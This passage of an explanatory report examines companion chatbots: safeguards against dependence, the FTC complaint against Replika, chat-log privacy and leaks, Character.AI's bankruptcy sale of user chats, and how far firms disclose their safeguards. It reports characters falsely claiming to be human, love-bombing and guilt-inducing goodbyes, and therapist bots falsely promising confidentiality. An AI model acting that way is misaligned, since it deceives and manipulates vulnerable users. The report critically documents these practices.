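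Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study health and technology, disputed this in an opinion paper in February 2026. Laestadius says it would be a mistake to expect much from reminders for people who knowingly seek out a chatbot, according to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. Some people confide in a chatbot because it isn't human, so the reminder repeats what mainly attracts them to it. Campos-Castillo told The Independent that these people believe a chatbot will not judge them, tease them or turn the whole school against them.

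Reminders that a chatbot is not human could also harm users. A user who has just said that she has nobody may feel worse when reminded that she is talking to a chatbot. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say* quotes Campos-Castillo on a young person who died by suicide and whose final message expressed a wish to join the chatbot in its reality. The researchers think reminders are less risky in less emotional conversations. Michigan State University (2026) reports that they also want studies of how reminders affect dependence.

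Their paper presents an argument, not an experiment, so it doesn't establish that reminders do harm. But other evidence supports the claim that knowing a chatbot is artificial offers little protection by itself. In the Reddit posts that Namvarpour and colleagues studied, users who knew this about their companion still felt guilt, obligation and grief. Guingrich and Graziano's results give some hope that a reminder could weaken a chatbot's effect on a user's other relationships by making the chatbot seem less human. They did not test this, though, and a reminder does not reduce the longing for company that made the chatbot seem human.

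A label at the top of the screen is also less convincing if the character contradicts it. In early November 2026, the law scholar Andelka Phillips asked several chatbots whether they were human. *The Ticker Tape*, a blog post by Phillips for the Foundation for Information Policy Research, quotes some of the replies. One Character.AI character laughed and said yes. Another, playing Oscar Wilde, insisted that he was "quite human". A Kindroid character claimed to have been born human and to travel through time, and a Nomi companion wrote, "I definitely think I'm human." On Nastia, one character admitted that it wasn't quite human, while another claimed to be "fully flesh and blood". Pi said plainly that it was an AI.

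These are a few selected chats, so they cannot show how often characters lie about being human. An Oscar Wilde character will deceive hardly anyone, and a user may want him to stay in character. The Nastia reply is more serious because nothing in the quoted exchange suggests fiction. A sensible rule would let characters stay in role during fiction but require a truthful answer when the user sincerely wants to know whether they are talking to a human. A model will sometimes misjudge which case applies, so it should tell the truth when in doubt.

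### Limits and encouragement to see other people

A usage limit is the only one of these safeguards that ends the conversation. Character.AI had a daily limit for minors for only a few weeks before it banned them from open-ended chat, so it had little time to learn whether a limit reduces dependence.

A fixed limit would interrupt the fantasy writer as well as the dependent user. It could also cause the distress that users have felt when companions changed or disappeared. For adults, a limit that the user chooses seems better. For example, a user could set the app in the afternoon to close at eleven that night, and lock the setting until morning. That would help someone who wants to cut down and can't, but not someone who doesn't want to.

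A companion could also encourage its user to see other people. Liao and colleagues counted such encouragement as protective in their simulated suicide crises, but that does not show whether lonely users act on it. Encouragement may not be enough. JCOTS describes an experiment with about 3,000 people in which uncritical agreement from an AI made later contact with humans feel like more effort, and people who talked to it were less satisfied with their real social lives. If a companion agrees with everything a user says and then suggests calling a cousin, the cousin may seem tiring by comparison. Making the companion a little less agreeable might help more than the suggestion.

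Google has more direct safeguards for minors, meant to stop its assistant from simulating intimacy, expressing personal needs or acting as a companion. A companion firm could not adopt all of these rules without giving up its product, but it could adopt the one against expressing needs, which would rule out "I exist solely for you" and most other guilt-inducing goodbyes.

### The complaint against Replika

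In January 2025, the advocacy groups Young People's Alliance, Encode and the Tech Justice Law Project asked the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, to investigate Replika's maker, Luka. They made two kinds of allegation.

The first concerned advertising. *AI Companion App Replika Faces FTC Complaint* (Chow, 2025) reports that the groups accused Luka of misrepresenting research, making unsupported health claims and inventing testimonials. The law project's own summary (TJLP, 2025) adds that some testimonials used real people's social media handles to make invented users look genuine, and that several advertisements targeted teenagers, although the app was officially for adults.

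The complaint also alleged that Replika's design features included companions sending users a blurred "romantic" image that produced an upgrade offer when clicked, and promoting the paid version at emotional or sexual moments in a conversation. Sam Hiner of the Young People's Alliance accused the companions of "love-bombing" new users with intimate messages to get them hooked.

Replika did not respond to repeated requests for comment from TIME or to a later request reported in The Independent's *Chatbots*. Before the complaint, its founder, Eugenia Kuyda, had answered criticism of harmful messages by telling the Washington Post that nobody can account for every possible thing people say in a chat, and that the technology had improved greatly. Her point is fair for unpredictable replies, but it doesn't address an upgrade offer attached to a blurred picture, which somebody at the company would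 have had to design.

The complaint makes allegations, and its drafters were looking for faults, but later research supports part of it. Ten months after the complaint, Rauh and colleagues still found daily rewards and relationship levels in Replika. They also recorded 26 cases of unclear, missing, delayed, false or misleading information in Replika, the most of any app they inspected. Neither their study nor the farewell study examined the testimonials. The FTC opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025, but JCOTS does not list Luka among the companies that received orders.

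### Can a firm be expected to reduce use?

An app that earns money from advertising or in-app currency loses income when people spend less time on it. Subscriptions may not fully solve this problem, because the firm still needs users to renew, even though a light user pays the same fee as a heavy user and costs less to serve.

Suppose a subscription costs $15 a month (all figures here are invented). A light user costs the firm $2 a month in computing and has a 15% chance of cancelling each month, while a dependent user costs $6 and has a 5% chance. The light user stays for about seven months on average and brings in $87 after computing costs. The dependent user stays for an average of 20 months and brings in $180. The firm would earn more from dependent users, even though they cost three times as much per month to serve.

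The farewell study suggests that the source of revenue isn't the whole explanation. Chai carried advertisements and had a lower rate of manipulative goodbyes than Replika, which relied more on subscriptions and other purchases. Flourish, which had none, is a public benefit corporation, meaning its legal purpose includes a public good as well as profit. It was also the only one of the six apps that sold no premium extras at the time. One app is too few to show that this legal form makes the difference, but it does show that a companion chatbot can let users leave without manipulating them.

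Users object to some manipulative replies, but not to the most effective kind. People who read the possessive and needy replies were much more likely to say they would quit the app. The reply that appealed to curiosity ("one more thing") kept users longest and did not make them any more likely to want to quit. A company guided only by its customers' reactions would therefore have good reason to drop the possessive and needy replies and keep the appeal to curiosity.

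Firms will probably add safeguards that barely reduce use, such as a notice after three hours. They are much less likely to adopt one that works well enough to shorten the average session, unless a law or lawsuit makes going without it more expensive. A regulator could test this by asking each firm how often a conversation ends within a minute of the user's first goodbye. Firms could calculate that figure from their logs without anyone reading the conversations.

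## Who can read the stored conversations, and what becomes of them?

Character.AI stores every exchange on its servers, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). Much safety work depends on such logs. A firm needs them to count how often its characters ignore a goodbye. When a user reports that a character told her to throw herself off a bridge, staff need the surrounding messages to see whether the line was part of an adventure story. Engineers need them to work out why no filter stopped it. Families may need the logs too. La Libre could show how Eliza had treated Pierre only because a record of their conversations survived.

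The same logs contain things that people have told nobody else. *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Character.AI had 12 million monthly users in October 2026, who typically spent two hours a day on the platform. A firm that deletes its logs every night cannot investigate the previous day's failures, but if it keeps them for years, thieves can steal them, curious employees can read them, and the firm can sell them.

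Some characters also mislead users about who can read their conversations. Smalley quotes a Character.AI chatbot that described itself as "a safe, confidential space to share openly". Jones (2026) recounts in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* that one therapist character that Hengesbach and Winters tested promised everything would stay "just between you and me". A language model makes such promises because a therapist probably would, but it has no control over what the firm stores. Firms could, at almost no expense, instruct every character to answer questions about privacy truthfully, even during role-play.

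### The people with access

At the smallest services, the developer may read the conversations himself. Noé Campo showed the Bureau of Investigative Journalism that he could open any conversation on Seewa AI, along with the photos users had uploaded, about a third of which were tagged as "intimate". His site falsely told users that all conversations were encrypted and stayed between them and their companion. Campo told the Bureau that he needed to encrypt everything as soon as possible, because people "absolutely send what you think they send".

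He had also built a system that emailed users who had been away for several days, using details from their last conversation. The sample message asked whether the user's boss was still annoying them. Users who complain to a companion about work might reasonably not expect to see those complaints used in marketing emails.

Minh Luong told the Bureau that he had seen many of the chat logs on OpenCharacter. He has since sold the platform to an undisclosed buyer. The sale of a working service would normally include its logs, and if this one did, users may not know who has them now.

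Rudolf Fancsiki and his wife read conversations on AICHIKI that have been flagged. This is ordinary moderation, and a service without it would be more dangerous. But because the firm has only two people, nobody else can check which conversations they open, or why.

The Bureau spoke to only four developers, too few to establish how common the practice is, but its findings show that a developer can read everything unless he has built something to prevent it. Larger firms have more people who may need access, and some of Character.AI's moderators were contractors. A careful firm would hide account names, record each time someone looked at a conversation, and let moderators open only those that a user or a classifier had flagged. Moderators would still need to read quite a lot of text, because they couldn't tell from a single message that a character had slowly changed its position on Prozac.

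### What each protection does

| Protection | What it helps against | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Short retention | Old messages turning up in a leak or sale | Recent messages |
| Limits on staff access | Curious employees and contractors | Authorised reviewers |
| Encryption in transit | Eavesdroppers on the network | Everyone with access at the firm |
| Encryption in storage | Someone who steals a disk or a copied file | Anyone with the key or a working login |
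| De-identification | Casual readers and searches by name | People who recognise the details |
| Training opt-out | Future models learning from the user's chats | Storage, staff access and models already trained |
| Deletion | Later access to the deleted copy | Copies made earlier, and trained models |

The word "encrypted" can mislead users, because a company that truthfully advertises encryption may still be able to read every message. Messaging apps such as Signal use end-to-end encryption, so only the two people talking have the keys and the company can't read their messages. A companion chatbot usually can't work this way, because the language model runs on the company's computers and needs readable text to reply. The service can encrypt a message on its way from the phone and again in storage, but it has to decrypt the message in between.

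Running the model on the user's phone would avoid this. However, phones can run only fairly small models, and the firm could not notice that a character had started encouraging self-harm unless it also put the safety checks on the phone.

Deleting conversations early protects users' privacy but can also destroy records that their families later need. If someone has used a companion every day for three years, a service that keeps messages for 30 days holds less than 3% of what she has written. But if she dies and her parents ask two months later what the character told her, the firm has nothing to give them. A reasonable compromise is to delete most conversations early and keep flagged ones longer, in a separate store that very few people can open. Users would lose old chats they may be fond of, so the service should let them download a copy first.

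De-identification removes names, addresses and similar details. It works badly on long conversations, because the rest of the story can identify the speaker. Suppose that Theo's user has mentioned a beagle, a change of schools in March, a brother in the navy and a nut allergy. Suppose also that each fact is true of one user in 50, and that the facts are unrelated. (The numbers are invented.) Among 20 million users, only about three would match all four:

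$$20{,}000{,}000 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{50}\right)^4 = 3.2$$

A fifth fact like these would reduce the expected number of matches to 0.06, so anyone who did match would almost certainly be her. A classmate would recognise her at once, though a stranger still wouldn't know her name. Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, told Smalley that many people don't realise how easily months of detailed chats can identify them. In 2023 Chai released 50 million partial conversations, which was safer than releasing whole ones because each piece contained fewer of these clues.

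### Two leaks

In September 2024, a breach of Muah.AI, an AI girlfriend service, exposed about 1.9 million email addresses, along with prompts users had written to generate images and characters. Many of the prompts were sexual, and some described child abuse. Because the addresses and prompts were stored together, anyone with the file could link sexual fantasies to users whose email addresses contained their names. Storing the two separately would have made the same theft much less harmful.

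In the other leak, which the security news site Cybernews discovered in 2025, a server used by two companion apps, Chattee Chat and GiMe Chat, was open to anyone who knew where to look. It exposed over 600,000 images and videos and more than 43 million messages from about 400,000 users, an average of over 100 messages each. A password would have helped, but encrypting the stored files probably would not have, because the exposed system was built to relay readable messages.

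Security at other apps was hard to judge from outside. In early 2024 the Mozilla Foundation, which makes the Firefox browser and reviews products for privacy, reviewed 11 romantic chatbots. It found that 64% had published no clear information on whether they used encryption, and 73% had published nothing on how they dealt with security flaws. Missing information doesn't prove that a firm's security is bad. However, anyone could check which passwords the apps accepted, and 45% allowed weak ones, including the single digit "1". The review is nearly three years old, so some apps may have improved.

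### What the policies allow

Character.AI's privacy policy gives the company more freedom to use chats than its characters' promises suggest. According to an automated assessment in July by Terms.Law (2026), a legal information site, the policy treats companion chats like any other collected content. The company can train models on them, draw inferences from them and use them in its ad-supported business. An earlier version, from August 2025, also covered voice recordings and sensitive information the company had inferred about users, according to ConductAtlas. It allowed public characters to stay on the platform after their creators deleted their accounts. That may suit a character's other users, but a character based on its creator's own life could remain public after the creator has left.

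BAA Atlas' *Does Character.AI train on your data?* explains that users in the European Economic Area and the United Kingdom can opt out of having their chats used to train generative models. The setting applies only to new content, so users cannot use it to withdraw earlier conversations from training. It also does not stop Character.AI from storing later chats.

Replika's *Privacy Policy*, as of April 2025, defines "you" as a user aged 18 or older and describes the company as the data controller, the legal term for the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. When the Mozilla Foundation reviewed the app, users could not delete individual messages or their chat history without deleting the whole account. Someone who regretted one confession therefore had to leave it stored or lose the companion. This also made deletion rarer, since few people who feel close to a companion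 will erase it to remove one conversation.

Chai, Nomi and Character.AI all reported training on users' conversations, so choosing one of these three firms over another won't by itself keep a user's conversations out of the training data.

This also happens with general-purpose chatbots. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), a Stanford study of six large American developers including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, found that all six appeared to train on users' chats by default, and four appeared to include children's chats. Stanford HAI's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* (2025) adds that some kept the data indefinitely, some let human reviewers read transcripts for training, and only some stated that they removed personal information first. The study's researchers read 28 policy documents and did not inspect the firms' systems, so they could establish what the policies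 allowed but not how often the firms did it.

The Stanford team recommends that firms train on chats only if users opt in, and that they filter out personal information by default. An opt-in makes particular sense for companion chatbots. A user who has described an assault to one may never have thought of the conversation as training material, and has more to lose if a model learns from it than someone who asked an assistant to fix a spreadsheet.

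### Italy's fine against Replika's maker

Italy has gone further than most countries in treating a companion chatbot's data practices as unlawful. Its data protection authority blocked Replika from processing Italians' data in February 2023 and fined the app's maker, Luka, €5 million in 2025.

One of its grounds was that Luka had not identified a legal basis for processing users' data at the time of the block. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation allows a firm to use personal data only for one of six reasons, such as the person's consent or the need to carry out a contract. A contract might justify storing past messages, because a companion chatbot needs them to continue a conversation, but training a new model on those messages is a different use that needs its own justification.

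The authority also found that Luka's privacy policy was inadequate and that the company had no way of checking ages, although it claimed to exclude minors. It also considered the age checks Luka had since added flawed, and opened a separate inquiry into how the company had trained the model behind Replika.

The block had much more visible effects than the fine. It changed the product for users everywhere within weeks, while the fine came more than two years later. The €5 million fine was large for a small company, but it was a quarter of the €20 million that Luka could have been fined in 2023 for ignoring the order.

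### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Another question is what happens to the logs when a firm runs out of money. Character Technologies filed in Delaware on 12 October 2026 for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, a procedure in which a company deals with its debts under court supervision. It sought to sell or license all or nearly all its assets, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026).

Two days later, attorneys general from 39 states and the District of Columbia warned the court that any buyer would have to meet nine conditions. *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats* (Rijo, 2026) lists several of them. The buyer would need effective age checks and would have to remove characters posing as therapists, doctors and lawyers. It could not train models on chats beyond what users had agreed to, and an advertising opt-out would have to apply to a user's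 whole account instead of a single device.

The wording of the privacy policy mattered at this stage because American bankruptcy law restricts the sale of personal information that a firm has told customers it won't transfer. Either the sale must be consistent with the policy, or the court must approve it after an independent privacy ombudsman has been appointed to advise on it. Character.AI argued that its policy already permitted the transfer. The states pointed to another sentence in it: "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration."

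On 27 October the US Trustee, the Justice Department office that oversees bankruptcies, called the policy "ambiguous" and asked for an ombudsman. Smalley reports that the company had updated the policy on 1 July, while it was "actively seeking to sell its assets". The Trustee wanted the company to show what earlier versions had promised and how it had told users about the changes. This was sensible, because a user who joined in 2023 may have confided in a character under quite different terms, and few people would have reread the policy in July to check for signs of a sale.

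On 30 October, Judge Brendan Shannon encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman but did not require one, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). The court later ordered the appointment at the states' urging. Nguyen (2026), in *Keeping Kids Safe*, reports that the Trustee chose Lucy Thomson, a data privacy expert, to advise the court on how any sale would affect users. The judge decides whether to adopt any conditions an ombudsman recommends.

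### A buyer one day old

On 14 November, Character.AI chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the stalking horse, the opening bidder that sets the minimum price in an auction. The company bid $10 million in cash plus some liabilities for the platform, and would collect $350,000 if another bidder won. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, found that it had been incorporated in Delaware only one day before it was chosen. Character.AI at first asked the court to keep the buyer's financial backer confidential, then disclosed that it was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. Constantin (2026), in *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say*, reports that a judge approved Smirks and Pangs as lead bidder on 24 November.

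Because the buyer was a company formed for a single purchase, users could not look up how it had treated anyone's data before. Such companies are common in these deals and are not evidence of bad intentions.

The sale contract gave users little to rely on either. Character.AI's promises to the buyer about users' consent, age checks and minors expired when the sale closed. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, explains that the deal also depended on a court order that let the chats move without anyone's further consent, freed the buyer from liability for earlier conversations, and imposed no duties the buyer had not accepted.

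On 20 November the states objected, and their coalition soon included 42 attorneys general. They argued that state law barred the company from selling users' personal information, especially chats that users had written as minors or that contained sensitive details. They asked the court to exclude at least these chats from the sale. Duncan (2026), in *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users' Private Chats*, adds that the buyer would not have had to honour requests to delete data.

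The data for sale also included risk scores that Character.AI had assigned to users it had flagged. A firm has good reasons to keep such scores, since they could make a character more careful with someone who was recently suicidal. But they also identify vulnerable people, and an advertiser or a blackmailer could use them without reading any conversations. A firm that creates records like this for safety should decide at the outset to delete them if the service changes owners.

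### The auction

Smirks and Pangs won the auction on 1 December. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* puts the winning bid at more than $32 million in cash and other consideration. The cash part was $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The buyer paid no more than about $1.30 in cash for each of the roughly 19 million adult American accounts, since the price also covered the brand, the apps and the AI models.

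Disney won a separate deal, under which it would pay $20 million for certain legal claims and a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of the company's intellectual property. The states had objected to this licence too. Immersive Holdings could buy the platform if the sale to Smirks and Pangs fell through. Both winning deals still depended on the court, and the company expected to complete them around 31 December.

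Character.AI rejects the description of the deal as a sale of user data to a data buyer. It says that Smirks and Pangs is acquiring the platform to keep it running, and that the chats are included so that users can continue their conversations. This argument has considerable merit, because the company had said it would otherwise wind the platform down, and users of other services have grieved when a companion disappeared. If the new owner received the characters without the chat histories, users would return to companions that didn't remember them.

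But the buyer's present plans don't limit what it can do later. If the platform loses money, the chats may become the buyer's most valuable asset. Saubestre told Smalley that the old privacy policy would bind a buyer unless users agreed to a change, but the states read this deal as leaving the buyer free to disregard the policy. The announcement describes Smirks and Pangs as committed to high standards of safety and privacy. The court could make that commitment binding by writing the important limits into its order, such as a ban on reselling chats and a right to have them deleted, and an honest buyer would lose little by accepting them.

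Saubestre would go further and have users opt in before their data moved. Many people would never answer the email, and the service would then have to delete their conversations. That seems like the right result for accounts that nobody has opened in two years. The service could ask active users the next time they log in.

The court appointed an ombudsman, so Calli Schroeder of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group outside the case, overstated the problem when she called bankruptcy a way to "get out of all your privacy obligations free of charge" (quoted in EPIC's *AI Weekly*). The objections may also have changed the deal. Before the auction, the states described a sale that included the accounts of 2.1 million minors, and the company announced afterwards that no under-18 accounts would go to the buyer.

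### Which children the exclusion covers

The 2.1 million accounts belong to people who gave an age under 18. A 14-year-old who entered an adult's birthdate may count as an adult in the sale, unless Character.AI's age model has flagged her as a minor. If 5% of the remaining 19 million American accounts belonged to minors (a hypothetical share), about 950,000 children's accounts would still go to the buyer.

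The exclusion for minors may not protect users who have since turned 18, such as someone who talked to a therapist character in 2024, when she was 16. The company's announcement excludes "accounts of under-18 users", which most naturally means people who are under 18 at the time of the sale. The states' objection covers chats that users wrote as minors, whatever their age now. The states' rule is better because these chats are no less private once the user turns 18. It is also fairly easy to apply where the birthdate is correct, since every message has a date.

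Character.AI's announcement contains no plan for the excluded accounts once the company has sold its platform. If a bankrupt company with few remaining staff keeps them, they could be less secure than before. Deleting them would remove that risk, though the company may have to preserve some as evidence in lawsuits. Teenagers should first have a chance to download what they want to keep.

### Why deleting a chat does not change the model

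The exclusion covers accounts and their associated data. The sale includes the AI models, which Character.AI trains on users' interactions, according to its training disclosure (cited by Jones).

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights. During training, software shows the model a piece of text, measures how badly the model predicted it, and adjusts the weights slightly so that it would do better next time. In the simplest version, one step looks like this:

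$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t; x_t)$$

Here *θ* stands for the weights, *x* for the text used in that step, and *L* for the size of the prediction error. The gradient ∇*L* is the direction of change in the weights that would increase the error fastest, so the step goes the opposite way, and *η* sets the size of the step. The text affects the weights during the update, so they do not change if the firm later deletes the text.

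Deleting a conversation after a model has trained on it doesn't undo its effect on the model, just as shredding one pupil's exam paper doesn't change an average the school has already worked out. The school could subtract the pupil's mark and recalculate, but a firm can't easily do the same with a model. Every later training step started from weights that the deleted text had already altered, so removing its contribution would also mean redoing those steps.

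Jones notes that a model may retain personal information from its training data, which someone can sometimes recover. This is more likely for text that appeared many times than for a sentence from one chat. Chats can also influence the model's behavior more broadly, which is harder to see. A model that has learned from users' chats to plead when they leave will keep doing so after the firm deletes all their messages.

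The reliable way to remove data from a model is to go back to a version from before it was trained on that data and retrain it without the data, which can be very expensive for a large model. Researchers have developed cheaper methods meant to make a model "unlearn" particular data, but it is difficult to prove that nothing remains. A filter that blocks certain outputs hides the information but doesn't remove it from the model.

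### Orders to destroy a model

American regulators have sometimes required firms to destroy models as well as data. Jones describes two such orders by the Federal Trade Commission, which the states also cited to the bankruptcy court. The FTC required Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, to destroy the models and algorithms it had built with biometric information collected through the app. In 2022, it required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo to destroy specified data about children who had used the Kurbo weight-loss program, along with any models or algorithms built using personal information collected through the program from children under 13.

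These orders remove the main benefit of taking data unlawfully. If a firm only had to delete the data, it could train a model on children's conversations and keep the improved model after it was caught. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators, has also named deleting a model as a possible remedy.

The states asked Judge Shannon to exclude certain kinds of sensitive data, and models trained on them, from the sale. Their case resembles Kurbo's in that Kentucky alleges Character.AI collected data from children under 13 without verifiable parental consent, used minors' disclosures to improve its model, and concealed that use. No court has ruled on these allegations, and both FTC orders were settlements, which do not oblige a bankruptcy judge to impose the same terms.

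Destroying the main models would also do much more harm here. It could end the service for millions of adults who did nothing wrong and leave less money for the company's creditors, who may include families suing over harm to their children. A narrower order could give the buyer a deadline to retrain the models without children's data and require it to destroy the old ones afterwards. Users would then face another change in how their companions talk.

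Such an order would be practical only if someone knows which conversations were used to train which model. According to the states' filings, Character.AI told its proposed buyer that it had kept records of where each model's training data came from and which consents applied. Jones wants the court to pause the sale until someone has examined these records thoroughly. A delay is risky because a bankrupt company can run out of money to operate the platform, but reviewing existing records might take only weeks. The review might also show whether Character.AI trained its models on Sewell Setzer's conversations, and whether the models now for sale still retain what they learned from them. The Garcia lawsuit left this unresolved when it settled in October.

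## What do firms disclose about their safeguards, and who checks it?

Someone who wants to know how a companion chatbot firm protects its users normally has to start with the documents on its website. Some of these commit the firm to almost nothing, while others contain claims that an outsider can test. Filings in Character.AI's bankruptcy were an unusual source because they described records that few users would otherwise have heard of, such as those showing where each model's training data came from.

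### What each kind of document commits a firm to

Terms of service set out what users may not do and how the firm may respond, but they rarely commit the firm to act. Readers can at least check whether a rule exists. When eSafety sent its notices in October 2025, Nomi's terms referred to unlawful and pornographic material but did not specifically forbid users to generate child sexual abuse material or instructions for suicide. Nomi's maker told the regulator that it considered such material unlawful or harmful, so the omission was probably due to careless drafting.

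Readers can also compare a service's rules with its characters. In reporting on Character.AI's many suicide-themed characters, Futurism noted that the platform's terms had forbidden promoting self-harm since at least October 2023, a year earlier. This comparison isn't possible on Nomi because users can't see each other's characters.

Community guidelines explain the rules in plainer language. Character.AI's guidelines ban self-harm content, according to ConductAtlas' *Wellbeing and Self-Harm Content Prohibition*. Users can learn what to report from the guidelines, but not how quickly the firm will act on a report or how often it agrees with one.

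In May 2026, the overview page of Character.AI's safety centre, a set of web pages about its safeguards, invited readers to learn about guidelines that keep the service "safe and welcoming for all". ConductAtlas' *Content Moderation Framework Disclosure* notes that the page did not describe moderation criteria, enforcement thresholds, automated systems or human review. Some of this may be on other pages, since eSafety's guide for parents, *Character.AI*, lists a separate page on moderation, but the overview itself was too vague for anyone to prove wrong.

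Chai Research is more specific in its Safety Center. It names Persona as the company that checks users' ages and promises that a character's creator will not learn who reported the character. A reader could open an account and see whether an age check appears.

California has required public documentation of training data since 1 January 2026. AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* explains that developers must describe the sources and types of content in their datasets and any changes they made to them. The law also covers anyone who substantially modifies a model, which could include a companion firm that fine-tunes another developer's model. But it requires only "high-level" information and does not define the term, and Conventus Law points out that it has no compliance mechanism.

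Character.AI discloses that it trains its models on users' chats, but readers can't use that disclosure to check whether the company's filters removed harmful chats first.

The best counts in transparency reports are those that somebody else can confirm. OpenAI, which makes a general assistant, says in *Trust & transparency* that it sent 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) from January to June 2026. NCMEC received those reports, so it would know if the number were false. The count doesn't show how much abuse material OpenAI missed.

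The companion firms' answers to eSafety on the same subject were much weaker. Character.AI reported to NCMEC the known abuse images it found in users' messages, but not the new material it detected there. Chub AI said it reported abuse images to an enforcement authority. Neither Chai nor Nomi said it reported such material to anyone, although American providers are legally required to report it.

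### Published crisis protocols

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) bars companion chatbots from talking to users unless the operator maintains a protocol to prevent the chatbots from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. The operator must also publish "details" of the protocol on its website, but the bill does not specify how much detail is enough.

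Firms have interpreted the law's protocol requirement freely. Chai's protocol is three sentences long, excluding headings and a one-line introduction. Inflection AI's published protocol for Pi has eight points. Replika has a short help article for users in crisis but does not present it as its protocol under the law, so Replika may describe its procedure elsewhere.

| | Chai's protocol | Pi's protocol | Replika's help article |
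|---|---|---|---|
| Cites the California law | No | Yes | No |
| How the service detects a crisis | Scans every user message | Not described | Not described |
| What the user gets | A refusal or safer reply, and a notification about crisis services | Encouragement to seek support, a link to local helplines, sometimes a pause | Advice to leave the app and call emergency services |
| Testing | Not described | Custom benchmarks and regular assessments | Not described |
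| Test results | None | None | None |

An older blog post by Replika describes a "Get Help" button above the text box. It opened nine categories, including "I can't sleep" and "I am in crisis", and the crisis option led to a warning screen with the US suicide hotline number. This safeguard works only if users recognise that they are in crisis and press the button.

Outsiders can test part of Chai's short protocol. A notification should appear when a user writes that she intends to hurt herself. A tester could send such a message, then a less direct one, such as "they'll manage better without me", and see whether the notification appears each time. Outsiders can't confirm that Chai scans every message. They also can't test Inflection AI's statement that it "regularly assesses" Pi's replies, because the company gives no dates or results.

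Firms also describe their safeguards in the law's terms. SB 243 requires "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal thoughts but does not define them. Anthropic calls its approach for Claude, a general assistant, "multi-layered" and "evidence-based". That may be accurate, but readers need to know what the evidence is. A useful protocol would state how much of the conversation the detector checks, what the service does if the detector fails or times out, and when the detector was last tested.

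### What six romantic chatbots promise on paper

*The Governance of Intimacy* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares the documents of three English-language platforms (Nomi, Replika and Grok's Ani) with those of three Chinese ones (Maoxiang, Zhumengdao and Xingye).

The researchers collected each platform's privacy policy and terms of service, and drew up a list of topics guided by European, Californian and Chinese privacy law. Two of them independently labelled every passage by topic, and the others cross-checked sections and discussed unclear cases. They did not calculate how often the two agreed, so readers can't tell how much the labels depended on interpretation. They studied only what the documents promise and did not test the apps.

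The greatest difference was in the protection of minors. According to their documents, the Chinese platforms use real-name verification to identify suspected minors and then restrict their accounts. On Maoxiang, the strictest, a minor's account can't create, comment, share or spend money, and a minor identified by real name can't remove these restrictions before turning 18.

Replika and Nomi state that they are for adults and may delete underage accounts, but they don't describe how they would find those accounts. Grok accepts users from age 13 and warns that its output may include "sexual situations", but its documents don't describe a restricted mode for minors.

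This does not show that Chinese teenagers are better protected in practice, since a child might use a parent's verified account. Firms may also do more than their policies describe. Replika's maker, for example, added age checks in 2023 under pressure from Italy's regulator, but Zhan and colleagues found no detection method in its documents. Still, a parent can hold Maoxiang to a specific claim, and Replika makes no comparable one.

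The moderation claims were vaguer. Every platform except Nomi stated that it may delete content that breaks the rules, suspend accounts and cooperate with authorities. Nomi's terms mentioned only removing objectionable content and ending accounts. Only Maoxiang specified how it reviews content, saying that it uses outside contractors. Stating that they "may" delete content does not commit the platforms to deleting it.

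Some firms' terms conflict with their privacy policies or with what they have said elsewhere. Grok's terms let the company share users' content for "any purpose", which contradicts its privacy policy. Nomi promises in its terms that deleted data "cannot be recovered", but it told eSafety that it fine-tunes models on users' conversations, and deleting the data doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it.

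Firms' past promises are also hard to find. Of the six, only Grok kept a public archive of its old terms, and outside the EU it could give notice of a change just by altering the date at the top. Nomi had not substantially revised its terms since 2023. Independent archives such as ConductAtlas, which stores dated copies, therefore help anyone trying to hold a firm to an earlier version.

### What firms admit when they have to answer

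Regulators can ask about safeguards that firms don't describe on their own websites. eSafety can enforce its notices with civil penalties and publish summaries of firms' answers. This is how outsiders learned that Chub AI checked none of its models' replies, which a firm would be unlikely to disclose voluntarily.

eSafety gave the four companion firms a list of AI safety frameworks and testing techniques and asked whether they used these or any others. None of the firms used any of the listed frameworks. Character.AI replied that its operations did "align with the underlying principles", although it did not explicitly address every aspect of them. Without knowing which aspects it left out, nobody can check that answer.

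All four firms reported red-teaming. Character.AI and Chai said they tested every model in use, and Chai said it did so before release. Nomi and Chub AI tested only some of theirs. Nomi said thousands of beta testers had tested its own model for child abuse material and self-harm. eSafety accepts that a small firm may lack the staff or money to test everything.

All four firms red-team their models, but this is weak evidence that the models resist attacks. Red-teaming can mean anything from a month of work by specialists to an afternoon of work by the founder, and eSafety's summary does not include how many attacks the testers tried or how many succeeded.

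Most of the firms also could not give error rates for their tools. However, eSafety defined the error rate as the share of all predictions that are wrong, which is a poor measure when crises are rare.

Suppose again that 1,000 of a million daily conversations involve someone at risk. The classifier in the earlier example, which caught 950 of the 1,000 and raised 9,990 false alarms, would have an error rate of 1.0%. A classifier that never flagged anything would miss all 1,000, but its error rate would be only 0.1%.

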